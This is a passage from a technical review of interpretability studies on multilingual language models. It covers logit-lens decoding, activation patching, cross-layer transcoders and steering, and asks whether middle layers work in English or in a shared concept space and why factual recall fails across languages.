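Wang and colleagues interpret layers 12 to 28 in LLaMA2, and 15 to 19 in BLOOM, as the stage where the model extracts the answer. The similarity test alone can't establish this. Prompts about the capital of Canada and the capital of Spain differ in their subjects as well as their answers, so similarity could drop because "Canada" has reached the last position. The evidence for extraction is that the lens starts to rank the right answer higher at the same layers. The order, relation first and answer later, also matches what Geva and colleagues found for English prompts.

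The early part of the similarity curve should be interpreted with more caution because all the KLAR prompts end with a colon, which LLaMA2 usually treats as a separate token. The last position therefore starts with an identical vector in English, French and Russian, and the high similarity in the first layers reflects punctuation. Chinese and Japanese use a different colon and don't show this effect when paired with English. BLOOM often joins the colon to the word before it, and its early similarity is lower. The colon can't account for the whole result, though, because BLOOM reaches the same peak with little contribution from it. The comparison in the table also largely cancels out the colon's effect, since all three kinds of pair share it.

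Wang and colleagues also tested which languages the middle layers decode into. They used a language classifier, fastText, to label the ten tokens that the lens ranked highest at each layer. In LLaMA2, whose training data is 89.7% English, the tokens in the middle and upper layers were mostly English, even for a question in Chinese. In BLOOM, whose training data is 31.3% English, they were a mix of Latin-script languages, including English, French, Spanish and German. Within each model, the mix was similar whatever the language of the question. This supports the idea of a shared space, but in BLOOM that space is not tied to a single language.

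The language labels are rough. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, warn that language identification may be unreliable on short outputs when the languages are closely related, and a token is often only part of a word. Wang and colleagues discarded labels with a confidence below 0.5. This cutoff probably favours English, because a classifier can recognise "Ottawa" more easily than a fragment of a Chinese character.

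### Models that learned less English

Llama-2 and BLOOM differ in size and vocabulary as well as in training languages. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared three more closely matched models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers: Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp. Swallow is Llama-2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half Japanese and half English. They tested the models on 166 words in four languages, using the prompt formats of Wendler and colleagues. Many of the words take several tokens, so they measured the probability of each token in turn at the same layer and multiplied the results.

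The middle layers decoded into these languages:

| Model | Answer due in Japanese | Answer due in Chinese | Answer due in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English | English | English |
| Swallow | English and Japanese | English, some Japanese | English, some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | mainly Japanese | Japanese more than English | English more than Japanese |

Multilingual models don't have to go through English in their middle layers. LLM-jp's middle layers lean towards whichever of its two training languages is closer to the language of the answer. Japanese also appeared in Swallow's middle layers, even though its training as a whole included about 20 English tokens for every Japanese one.

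Differences in vocabulary may explain part of the contrast. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens and represents many Japanese characters as sequences of bytes. Multiplying the bytes' probabilities gives these characters a low probability. Swallow has about 43,000 tokens and LLM-jp about 97,000, so more Japanese words can appear in the lens's output. Spelling may also help explain why Japanese scores well when the answer should be in Chinese. Zhong and colleagues chose word pairs that are written differently in the two languages, but their example, 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese ("principle"), has the same first character in both.

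They also asked the models, in Japanese, in which month the school year starts in Japan (April). Llama-2's middle layers favoured "September" and "nine", which would be right for an American school, and the correct month appeared only in later layers. The wrong number appeared in just one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp's. This is only one question, but here Llama-2's late layers corrected the answer as well as changing its language, which is the reverse of the Ottawa error.

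Results from other multilingual models support this. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) repeated the translation test with only non-English source and target languages. They used Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, listed here in order of increasing multilingual ability. English still competed strongly with the target language in Llama-2's layers, less so in Aya-23's and least in Apertus's, where the target language also became dominant earlier.

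### Running text and newer models

Single words in fixed prompts are an artificial test. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, while "du" and "le" did not. Across the sentences, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. In Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, prepositions and articles seldom did, perhaps partly because a word like "du" has no single English equivalent to look for. Answers to factual questions are nearly always nouns or names, so they belong to the group of words that most often appear in English first.

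For Mandarin text, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared in the middle layers was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya-23, the most multilingual model, had the lowest share. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may also rely more on English, but Aya-23 has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and had a lower share. For Dutch, French and German, the figures also include words spelled the same in English, such as the Dutch "water", and nobody can tell which language the layer represented for those words.

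The sequence from English to the language of the answer also appears in more recent models. *OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build an open model for Southeast Asian languages, ran the Chinese cloze test at successive points during training. It reports that in its 7-billion-parameter models nothing was readable below layer 20, English led at around layer 24, and later layers shifted towards Chinese. English was ahead at layer 24 throughout training. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, Qian and Scherrer mostly place the choice of a particular non-English output language at layers 22 to 24. Their main evidence comes from patching, and a check with the lens supported it.

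### What the lens can and cannot name

Nearly all of these results depend on the output matrix, which has a row for "flower" and a row for 花 but none for the concept of a flower. Even if a vector were neutral between languages, the lens would still have to print some word, and that word is more likely to be English because more English words are single tokens. An English word in the middle layers could therefore come from an English representation or from a neutral one whose nearest word is English.

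The lens doesn't always print English, either. *RomanLens* (2025) decoded Llama-2-13B while it translated the French word for "time" into Hebrew. The Hebrew word appeared first in Latin letters, as "zman", and then in Hebrew script. Greek and Arabic words also appeared in Latin letters first. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) finds such spellings in the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B when the model converts Malayalam text into five other scripts. A classifier could easily mistake these Latin spellings of target-language words for some European language, which might account for a little of the Latin-script mixture that Wang and colleagues found in BLOOM.

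Japanese and Chinese cause the opposite problem because they share many characters. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to Qwen-3 and two other models, and could only distinguish English tokens from non-English ones. By that coarser measure, Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than Swallow did.

Problems with numerical answers avoid much of the difficulty, as do ECLeKTic's questions about years. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracked how the lens ranked the correct answer to maths problems, and found the same progression through the layers across languages. High-resource languages, those with plenty of training text, had internal states more similar to those for English. This is good evidence for a common process, and the evidence doesn't depend on English words appearing anywhere.

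Bayazit and colleagues tested the lens most directly, by reading the same vectors with the plain lens, the tuned lens and a method that involves no decoding. At each layer, this third method fits one cluster of vectors for every language, using text in that language, and then finds the cluster that a new vector most resembles. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the plain lens gave English much more weight than the clusters did, especially between the middle of the network and three-quarters of the way up. The clusters and the tuned lens both favoured the language of the question. In the two models with published training checkpoints, OLMo-2 and Apertus, the decoded language seldom matched the language of the nearest cluster at any point in training.

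Each of these methods has its own bias. The tuned lens tends to show the final language early, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The clusters come from text in each language, so they pick up any trace of the question's language. Martins and Dunn's results suggest that these traces remain in the middle layers. A vector can be in the Chinese cluster and still decode as "Ottawa". Bayazit and colleagues don't claim to know which method comes closest to what the model computes, since there is no independent record of its internal language to check them against.

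## Whether the shared space is English or neutral between languages

Researchers can't use the logit lens to distinguish an English word from a neutral concept that lies close to one, so they have to change the vectors and see how the output changes.

### Three readings and what they predict

The model may translate the question into English, work on it in English and translate the result back (the translation reading). Schut and colleagues defend a version of this, in which models make their main choices in a space built around English. Wendler and colleagues favour the shared-code reading, in which the middle layers use one code for all languages, and that code is closer to English words than to those of other languages. The model may also process each language separately from the first layer to the last (the separate-processing reading). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes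 this possibility as a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel.

The readings make different predictions about interventions:

| Intervention | Translation into English | Shared code | Separate processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a concept's vector from a German prompt into a French one | Concept changes | Concept changes | Output breaks down |
| Average a concept's vectors over several languages | No harm | No harm | Output breaks down |
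| Use a vector from English text in place of one from the output language | Clear improvement | Little difference | Worse output |
| Train on an even mix of languages without English | No shared layers | Shared layers | No shared layers |

Experiments that move or average vectors can provide evidence against separate processing for each language, but they can't show whether the shared space is English or neutral. If a model first turned the German "Buch" and the Spanish "libro" into English, both would become the vector for "book", and their average would still work. Only the comparison with English vectors and the training experiment provide evidence on that question.

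### Moving a concept between prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched vectors between translation prompts that shared neither a language nor a concept. The prompts followed Wendler and colleagues' layout. In their main example, one prompt is for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other is for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position of the German-to-Italian prompt into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

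They did this at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, for 200 pairs of prompts. They also counted every translation listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so a model that chose "boutique" over "magasin" for "shop" still got credit. With the layers numbered from 0 to 31, the result was:

| Layer of the patch | Most probable output | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬, "lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
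| 12 to about 16 | limone, "lemon" in Italian | The language |
| From about 16 | libro, "book" in Italian | The language and the concept |

A vector from layer 14 evidently encodes that the answer should be in Italian, but not yet the concept of a book. The later layers still get the concept of a lemon from the French word in the prompt, and they produce the Italian word for it. So the output language can change while the concept stays the same.

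Dumas and colleagues point out that this result fits two accounts. The model may represent the concept independently of language and then express it in the output language. Or it may hold a distinctly French version of "lemon" and translate it into Italian using a mechanism specific to that pair. With ten languages, the model would need ten ways of putting a concept into words under the first account and 90 mappings under the second.

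To distinguish between the two accounts, they patched at the last token of the word to be translated, where the concept should first form. They replaced the vector there at every layer from a chosen one onwards, because the prompt's last position collects the concept over several layers. When they replaced the vectors for the French "lemon" with those for the German "book", the model produced the Chinese word for "book" with high probability, so the patch changed the concept but not the output language. The patch had to begin by layer 15, because after that the prompt's last position had already collected the original concept.

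Next came the averages. Suppose the vector for a concept is the sum of a part $c$ for the concept and a part $\ell_i$ for language $i$. Then the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(c + \ell_i\right) = c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_i$$

Averaging preserves the concept and mixes only the language parts if the two are represented separately. If they are entangled, with no common $c$, the model should not be able to use the average to translate from French to Chinese.

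They averaged the vectors for a concept over prompts with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. This raised the probability of the right Chinese word above what a single source prompt had given. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit came from mixing languages. They found the same improvement in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B.

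Chinese was both one of the five input languages averaged and the language of the answer, so part of the gain could come from the Chinese word itself. But that can't explain why the single German vector worked. In another test, the model had to define the averaged concept in a sentence. Its definitions were about as close to the dictionary's as when it saw the word directly, or slightly closer.

### When the shared space forms and how good it is

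Körner and colleagues repeated the averaging test with tighter controls. They left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average, but kept Cantonese when the answer was due in Chinese. They used 398 different nouns and checked whole words instead of first tokens. Their main model was the mainly European EuroLLM-1.7B, whose developers had kept 26 snapshots from its training.

For most language pairs, patching in the average produced the right word at least as often as asking for the translation. This was already true of early training snapshots, which showed little sign of a first phase in which each language had its own space that later merged with the others.

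The output language mattered more than the input language. Patching helped most when the answer had to be in English, less when it had to be in Chinese, and least when it had to be in Russian. This order roughly matches the languages' shares of the training text. A model can therefore represent a concept well and still express it badly in Russian. Translation to and from Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers added texts aligned across several languages rather than mainly with English. But they also added more high-quality text then, so the aligned texts may not account for all of the improvement.

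Native speakers then read the outputs and found that some of the apparent gains came from removing an ambiguity, which is useful but doesn't mean that the model had a better grasp of the concept. The French "avocat" means both "avocado" and "attorney". The model chose "avocado" without the patch and "attorney" with it, and the answer key had "attorney". Averaging over many languages keeps the meaning they share and drops a double meaning peculiar to French. Similarly, with the patch the model stopped copying the French "tour" into English and gave "tower". The same effect may account for some of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues saw.

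### Features that several languages share

Patching a whole vector shows that it holds a usable concept, but gives little idea of the parts inside. Single neurons don't help much, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs with parts that are easier to interpret. It takes the vector $h_\ell$ that enters the MLP in layer $\ell$ and turns it into a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero for any one token:

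$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Each entry of $z_\ell$ is called a feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second formula rebuilds the output of the MLP in layer $\ell'$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones, which is why this version is called a cross-layer transcoder. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to make the copy accurate, with a penalty for using many features at once. Researchers can look up which texts activate a feature and trace how features influence one another and the model's output.

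Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, one group of features stood for smallness, another stood for the idea of opposites, and a third promoted words for "large". Other features tracked the language of the prompt and steered the output towards "large", "grand" or 大. The groups they labelled multilingual contained 27 features, 20 of which were active in all three languages.

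They then changed one part of the computation at a time in Claude itself:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from English. Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the early features that detect the prompt's language. Claude gave the same answer in a different language.

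The synonym features needed six times their normal strength, well outside the model's usual range. But the effect began at about four times the normal strength in all three languages, which suggests that the feature group had much the same function in each.

To test whether this held beyond one example, Lindsey and colleagues ran paragraphs on many topics through the model, along with their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either, then compared the result with the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was low at the beginning and end of the network and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French.

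Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. Interventions on the original model guard against the transcoder working differently from the model it copies, but they can't correct for this selection of examples.

### A model that never learned English

Claude learned a lot of English, so the features it shares across languages might still be English features that French and Chinese text also activates. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues tested this possibility in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the English share ranging from 90% down to 20%, an equal share. They also trained one model on only the other four languages, in equal parts.

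For each feature $f$, they counted how often text in each language activated it and computed

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the share of activations that come from language $l$. The score is zero for a feature that only one language activates and highest for a feature that all of them activate equally.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. Models with only four layers did not show this pattern. The model trained without English did, with a peak at layers 5 and 6, although it had no dominant language to translate into. Some stray English must have remained in its training web pages, but probably too little for the middle layers to depend on. This is the best evidence against the idea that models translate into English, though it comes from a model with under 200 million parameters.

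The transition back to a particular language depends partly on a few features in the last layers, some of which are active on more than half of all tokens in their language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off these features for one language and added those of another, words in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking. Getting the exact word usually took more changes or several attempts at different strengths. These late features receive information from early features and from the tokens themselves, so this swap and the one that worked on Claude's early language features may affect the same process at two points.

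English had fewer of these high-frequency features than the other languages. The researchers suggest that English is the default output, so the model relies less on these features to produce it. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude, where the features for "large" tend to raise the probability of the English word directly, while the French and Chinese words rely more on extra features specific to their language.

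### How much of the advantage of English is real

Schut and colleagues base their case for an English-centred space mainly on steering. Steering a model towards love, for example, means taking the difference between its vectors for sentences about love and sentences about hate, and adding it to the residual stream as the model writes. They collected sentences for 72 words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and tested whether steering made a model use each word in a sentence it wrote in a given language. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was meant to write in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language should work equally well if the space were truly universal.

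That inference is weaker than it looks, because English text could give a cleaner measurement of a concept that all the languages share. The models know English better and split it into fewer tokens. Mixtral, for example, splits the Mandarin words in this set into 3.5 tokens on average and the English words into 1.3. Averaging over several languages works better than using one, which shows that noise matters. A fairer test would compare the English vector with an average over the other four languages.

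Körner and colleagues ran a comparable test with patches. They took vectors from prompts that only asked the model to copy an English word and compared them with the averages that excluded English. When the answer had to be in English, the English vectors were slightly better at first. When it had to be in Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the averages and sometimes did worse. On the translation reading, the English vectors should have been the ideal input for the late layers whatever the output language. The comparison is imperfect because it sets a single copying task against an average over up to 42 language pairs, but the result counts against the idea that the model needs an English word before it can produce a Russian one.

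English is also special in that Gemma-3-4B's vectors carry the choice of English as the output language before they carry usable content. Qian and Scherrer took vectors from prompts that asked for a translation into English and patched them into prompts that asked for another language. At layers 15 and 16, the patch began to switch the output to English, whether or not the two prompts contained the same sentence. The source prompt's sentence began to matter at layer 17. Accuracy on a multiple-choice reading test jumped at the same layer. For questions that the model had got right in one language and wrong in another, patching in the vector from the successful run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A vector from a different question never did better than chance.

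English therefore first appears as a setting, not as a translated sentence. The content appears while that setting is in place, before later layers choose another language. The setting and the content are clearly separate signals, although their order could be taken as some support for the translation reading. The order also varies between models. Dumas and colleagues found that LLaMA2 chose Italian before the concept appeared.

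### Language information in every layer

Martins and Dunn come closest to defending the view that models process languages separately. They showed that sentence vectors cluster by language, and they trained a simple classifier to identify about 200 languages from the sentence vectors of Llama 3.2 1B. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. If the middle layers discarded information about the language, the score should have dropped sharply there.

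Another test by Martins and Dunn shows that the classifier doesn't rely on spelling alone. They used strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They placed an unmistakably Spanish, Portuguese or French sentence before these strings and averaged only the vectors of the ambiguous part. The words were identical each time, but their vectors shifted with the language of the preceding sentence, and the shifts were larger in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. The middle layers therefore hold language information that the model has taken from context, in addition to traces of the original spelling.

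A classifier, like the logit lens, can't show whether the model uses this information to process the content differently, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) also stresses. The middle layers must at least encode the output language, or the model couldn't answer in Chinese. Dumas and colleagues moved that information when their patch changed the Chinese word for "lemon" into the Italian one. Martins and Dunn accept that their results are compatible with content being represented in a form common to all languages.

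The evidence also weighs against separate processing for each language. A representation of "book" taken from German works in a French-to-Chinese prompt, and one that mixes several languages works even better. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the attention heads most important for correct translation also strongly affect whether a model writes grammatical sentences in a single language, which is hard to reconcile with separate machinery for each language pair. Some processing is still language-specific, including most of the circuits that predict articles and similar small words in the transcoder study.

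The shared-code reading therefore fits the evidence best, with two changes. The code exists alongside information about language instead of replacing it, and the model turns it into English by default. Calling the space "neutral" is also too strong. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared where models trained on English alone and models trained on English and a second language placed English concepts such as "wedding dress". Adding a second language shifted these positions more than they varied between English-only runs, and the shift was on average largest in the middle layers. Different second languages could move the same concept in opposite directions. A space shaped by every training language is shared but need not be neutral, and if much of the training data is English, the space will probably reflect English usage most.

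### Why common nouns don't settle the matter for facts

A translation prompt already contains the concept, so the model only has to recognise "Buch" and express it in another language. To answer "What is the capital of Canada?", the model has to retrieve "Ottawa" from its weights because the prompt doesn't contain it. Patching copies a vector but doesn't show which weights produced it.

Suppose LLaMA2 stored two records of Canada's capital, one activated by "Canada" and the other by 加拿大. Both could add the same vector for Ottawa to the residual stream, and the late layers could express it in any language. Patching and averaging that vector would work as they do for "book". But further training that corrected or erased the English record might leave the Chinese one unchanged.

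Schut and colleagues came closer to the question by using facts about capitals. They blended the vectors for the Dutch and the English question in varying proportions:

$$\alpha\, h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) + (1-\alpha)\, h(\text{capital of Canada})$$

Given a blend of the two questions' vectors, the model still answered about as accurately as it did for the original questions, mostly in English. This suggests that the two vectors represent the fact in compatible ways. But both may already contain Ottawa by that point, so the result doesn't show whether the model retrieved it from the same place for both questions. Restoring a damaged state also worked best at similar layers for every language, but two separate records of the fact could easily sit in the same layers.

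Claude's answer about the opposite of "small" is better evidence of shared storage, because "large" doesn't appear in the prompt either. The pair resembles a fact triple with "small" as the subject, "opposite" as the relation and "large" as the object. But the step from the idea of an opposite to the idea of largeness seems to work by changing the attention pattern, which the transcoder treats as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues, who name this as a weakness of their method, therefore couldn't observe the lookup, which is the step that matters most for facts.

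Results from translation may not carry over to recall in other respects. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order for factual questions, with the content reaching the last position before the language. Dumas and colleagues also tested only simple concepts, mostly things one can draw, and left out words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

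Frequency may be the most important difference. Words for "book" and "small" appear often in every language and in similar contexts, so training has many chances to align them. A fact about a German voice actor may appear only a handful of times, all in German. Körner and colleagues found that even among nouns, patching worked less well for rarer ones, and that the model almost never produced some of them correctly. For the least frequent words translated from French and Spanish into English, the averaged vector caused more errors than it prevented.

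## Failures before the answer is found

For common nouns such as "book", the middle layers hold much the same content across languages. This shared content helps the model answer a Chinese question about Canada's capital only if the model links 加拿大 to its representation of Canada, recognizes that the answer should be a capital, and retrieves Ottawa from its weights. If any of these steps fails, the late layers have no correct answer to express in Chinese.

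### Matching names across languages

In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that match names well across languages also recall facts more consistently. They tested 12 open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on the KLAR facts in 17 languages (136 language pairs). Three of the four model families, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, were trained on highly multilingual text, and the fourth, OLMo 2, was trained mainly on English.

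They measured entity alignment by translation. A prompt gives three names with their translations, such as フランス and "France", and then a fourth name for the model to translate. They did this for the subject and the object of each of the 2,619 facts, in both directions. For subjects in languages $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$\text{align}(a,b) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{a\to b}}{2619} + \frac{N_{b\to a}}{2619}\right)$$

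where $N_{a\to b}$ is the number of subjects that the model translates correctly from $a$ into $b$. A translation counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the output, so a lucky first token isn't enough.

They then asked the models the factual questions, with three solved examples before each, and computed how consistent the answers were between every pair of languages. Across the 136 pairs, consistency correlated with subject alignment at more than 0.7 and with object alignment at more than 0.5. The link was weaker in OLMo 2 than in the other families.

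These correlations have other possible explanations. A model trained on little Hebrew text will translate Hebrew names badly and also recall few facts in Hebrew, even if neither problem causes the other. Shared spelling both raises consistency and makes names easier to translate. And the 136 pairs aren't independent observations, since each language appears in 16 of them.

Consistency was nearly always lower than object alignment. This makes sense, because a model that can't turn "Ottawa" into its Korean name is unlikely to give the right answer in both English and Korean. But that is a problem with producing the answer, so it is weak evidence about failures before the answer is found. Consistency can be higher than object alignment, because object alignment divides by all the facts, while consistency divides only by those the model gets right in at least one language. This happened only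 with the smallest OLMo 2, which gets few facts right in most languages and so has a small denominator for consistency.

Liu and colleagues also looked at individual facts, counting a fact as aligned for a pair of languages if the model could translate either the subject or the object in at least one direction. When the model failed all four translations for a fact, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. They conclude that alignment is a prerequisite for consistency, or at least a bottleneck.

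Their counts also show how little this bottleneck matters in the better models. The last column below divides the number of facts with no successful translation by the number that were not right in both languages. It gives the largest share of these failures that a complete breakdown in matching names could explain:

| Model | Right in both languages | No name translated | Failures this could explain, at most |
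|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 12% | 41% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24% | 12% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 35% | 6% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | under 1% | 1% |

The definition of alignment is lenient, though, because a fact passes even if the model can translate "Ottawa" but not "Canada". Models may therefore fail to recognise more subjects than the table suggests. The names in KLAR are also easy. More than half of its facts concern capitals, continents, jurisdictions or official languages, so many of the names are those of widely mentioned countries and cities. Models would probably do worse on less common names such as Tobias Meister.

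Translating a name is also different from recognising it. A model can spell a Japanese musician's name in Latin letters without knowing anything about the musician. It can translate a name correctly when three examples make the task obvious, but fail to connect the same name with the right facts when it appears in a question.

### Putting the English name in the question

A better test is to change the name and see whether the answer improves. Liu and colleagues did this in two ways, leaving the rest of the question in its original language. SubSub replaces the subject with its English name, so in a Japanese question about the capital of France, フランス becomes "France". SubInj keeps the original name and adds the English one in brackets, as in フランス (France).

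Average accuracy across the languages changed as follows:

| Model | Original question | SubSub | SubInj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51% | 56% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27% | 28% | 31% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% | 54% | 56% |

SubInj also raised average consistency from 74% to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 39% to 55% in OLMo 2 13B. It beat SubSub in every model, so the original name was still useful. The gains were larger for languages with non-Latin scripts, in which names share few or no tokens with their English versions.

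In the multilingual families, larger models gained less, presumably because they already matched most names. Larger OLMo 2 models gained more, likely because they recall many more facts in English that they miss when the question is in another language.

To check whether any second name would help, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with Spanish and Japanese names in four of the models. In OLMo 2 13B, adding the Spanish name raised accuracy from 43% to 53%, but adding the Japanese name raised it only to 45%. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 71% to 75% with the Spanish name and to 73% with the Japanese one. Replacing the original name with the Japanese one lowered accuracy to 27% in OLMo 2 13B and 66% in Llama 3.1 8B. So the language of the added name matters, and repetition alone can't explain most of the gain from adding the English name. Spanish isn't a fully separate test, because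 many names are spelled the same in Spanish and English.

When adding "France" turns a wrong answer into a right one, the fact must have been in the weights, and the model must have understood the rest of the question well enough to use it. The model may have failed to recognise フランス, but other explanations are possible. An English word in the prompt may make the model rely more on the way it recalls facts in English, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Or the model may recognise both names but have stored this fact so that only "France" retrieves it.

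With either change to the prompt, the right answer ranked higher under the logit lens in all seven languages that Liu and colleagues tracked, particularly in the later layers. This result fits all three explanations, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Tests that use direct questions may also understate how much difficulty models have with names in ordinary use. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) embeds the subject in a passage of natural text instead of naming it in the question. This consistently lowered recall across several model families and five languages, though larger models lost less. Using real names instead of invented ones in the passage had no systematic effect.

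### How many errors happen this early

Lu and colleagues tried to count the errors at each stage in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. Their dataset has 477 facts from ten relations, such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument. They gave the model each fact as an unfinished sentence in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, without solved examples, for a total of 2,385 prompts. For each prompt, they used the logit lens to check whether the right English answer was the top token at the last position after layer 21.

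Out of every 1,000 prompts, the model answered 213 correctly. In another 171, the English answer ranked first at layer 21 but the final answer was wrong, so these are conversion failures. In the remaining 616, the final answer was wrong and the English answer did not rank first at layer 21. Lu and colleagues treat these 616 prompts, 78% of the errors, as failures of recall.

The split depends heavily on the layer, as their own counts for other layers show:

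| Layer | Wrong, English answer on top | Wrong, English answer not on top |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94 | 693 |
| 21 | 171 | 616 |
| 22 | 193 | 594 |
| 25 | 194 | 593 |
| 26 | 401 | 386 |
| 27 | 341 | 446 |

(All figures are per 1,000 prompts, and the other 213 are the correct answers.)

At layer 26, conversion failures are slightly more common than recall failures. Layer 21 is a reasonable choice, because the English answer ranks first there on average for prompts the model gets right. The sudden jump at layer 26 may come partly from lenient matching. Lu and colleagues accept any token that forms part of the right answer, so even a single letter could count, and the last layers may produce more such fragments. Still, a recall failure should mean that the answer never formed, and a check at one layer can't establish that. Counting a prompt as recalled if the answer ranked first at any layer would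 reduce the number of recall failures below 616.

The model also doesn't always need the English answer. For 123 of the 508 prompts it got right, the correct English answer was not ranked first at layer 21. Some of these answers may have formed directly in French or Spanish, or at a different layer.

A more important problem is that the model doesn't know all of these facts in English either. Its English accuracy was 61.3% on the half of the data that Lu and colleagues kept for testing. If that holds for the whole set, the model misses about 387 of every 1,000 facts in English, and these misses don't contribute to the gap between languages. Even if all 387 are among the 616 recall failures counted at layer 21, that leaves 229 recall failures for facts the model gets right in English, compared with at most 171 conversion failures. By that count, recall failures account for more of the gap.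 By the layer-26 count, the same calculation leaves none, and we can't tell from the data which stage matters more.

Some errors come from flawed prompts and are hardly failures of recall. Among the published examples, the Japanese and Korean prompts about elephants are complete sentences meaning "Elephants are classified biologically", so the natural next token is a full stop, not "mammal". The Korean prompt for the *Iliad* never mentions the *Iliad* and is instead a question about which language Greek was originally written in.

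The scores by language suggest that recall depends heavily on how the model is asked for a fact. Given unfinished sentences to complete, the model got 46.4% right in French and 36.2% in Spanish, but 10.5% in Korean, 6.5% in Japanese and 2.4% in Chinese. The same model averaged 65% in tests by Liu and colleagues, who put three solved examples before each question. The tests used different facts and scoring, so the results aren't directly comparable. Even so, a model that can recall this many facts probably fails on many of the unfinished sentences because it doesn't process them as questions to answer.

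### A weaker signal about what the question asks

Lu and colleagues' own explanation is similar. They think the model doesn't make enough use of its English process for recalling facts when a question is in another language. In English, information about the relation reaches the last position before the answer does. For "The official religion in Thailand is", the lens may show "religion" there first, then "Buddhism".

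At layer 16, the relation was the lens's top token for 43.30% of the English prompts and 32.65% of the others, counting English synonyms that GPT-4o rated as close enough. The right answer also appeared less often in the following layers for the non-English prompts, although for both groups it began to appear at about layer 15 and peaked at layer 21.

This is a plausible cause of weaker recall, but the measure favours English. A vector that represents the relation as 宗教 ("religion") would not count. The model can also answer correctly without a readable relation word, since it answers 61.3% of the English prompts correctly but shows the relation at layer 16 in only 43.3%. Blocking attention gives better evidence that the relation matters. When Lu and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the relation or the subject, performance fell most when they did so at layers 10 to 20,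 in English and the other languages.

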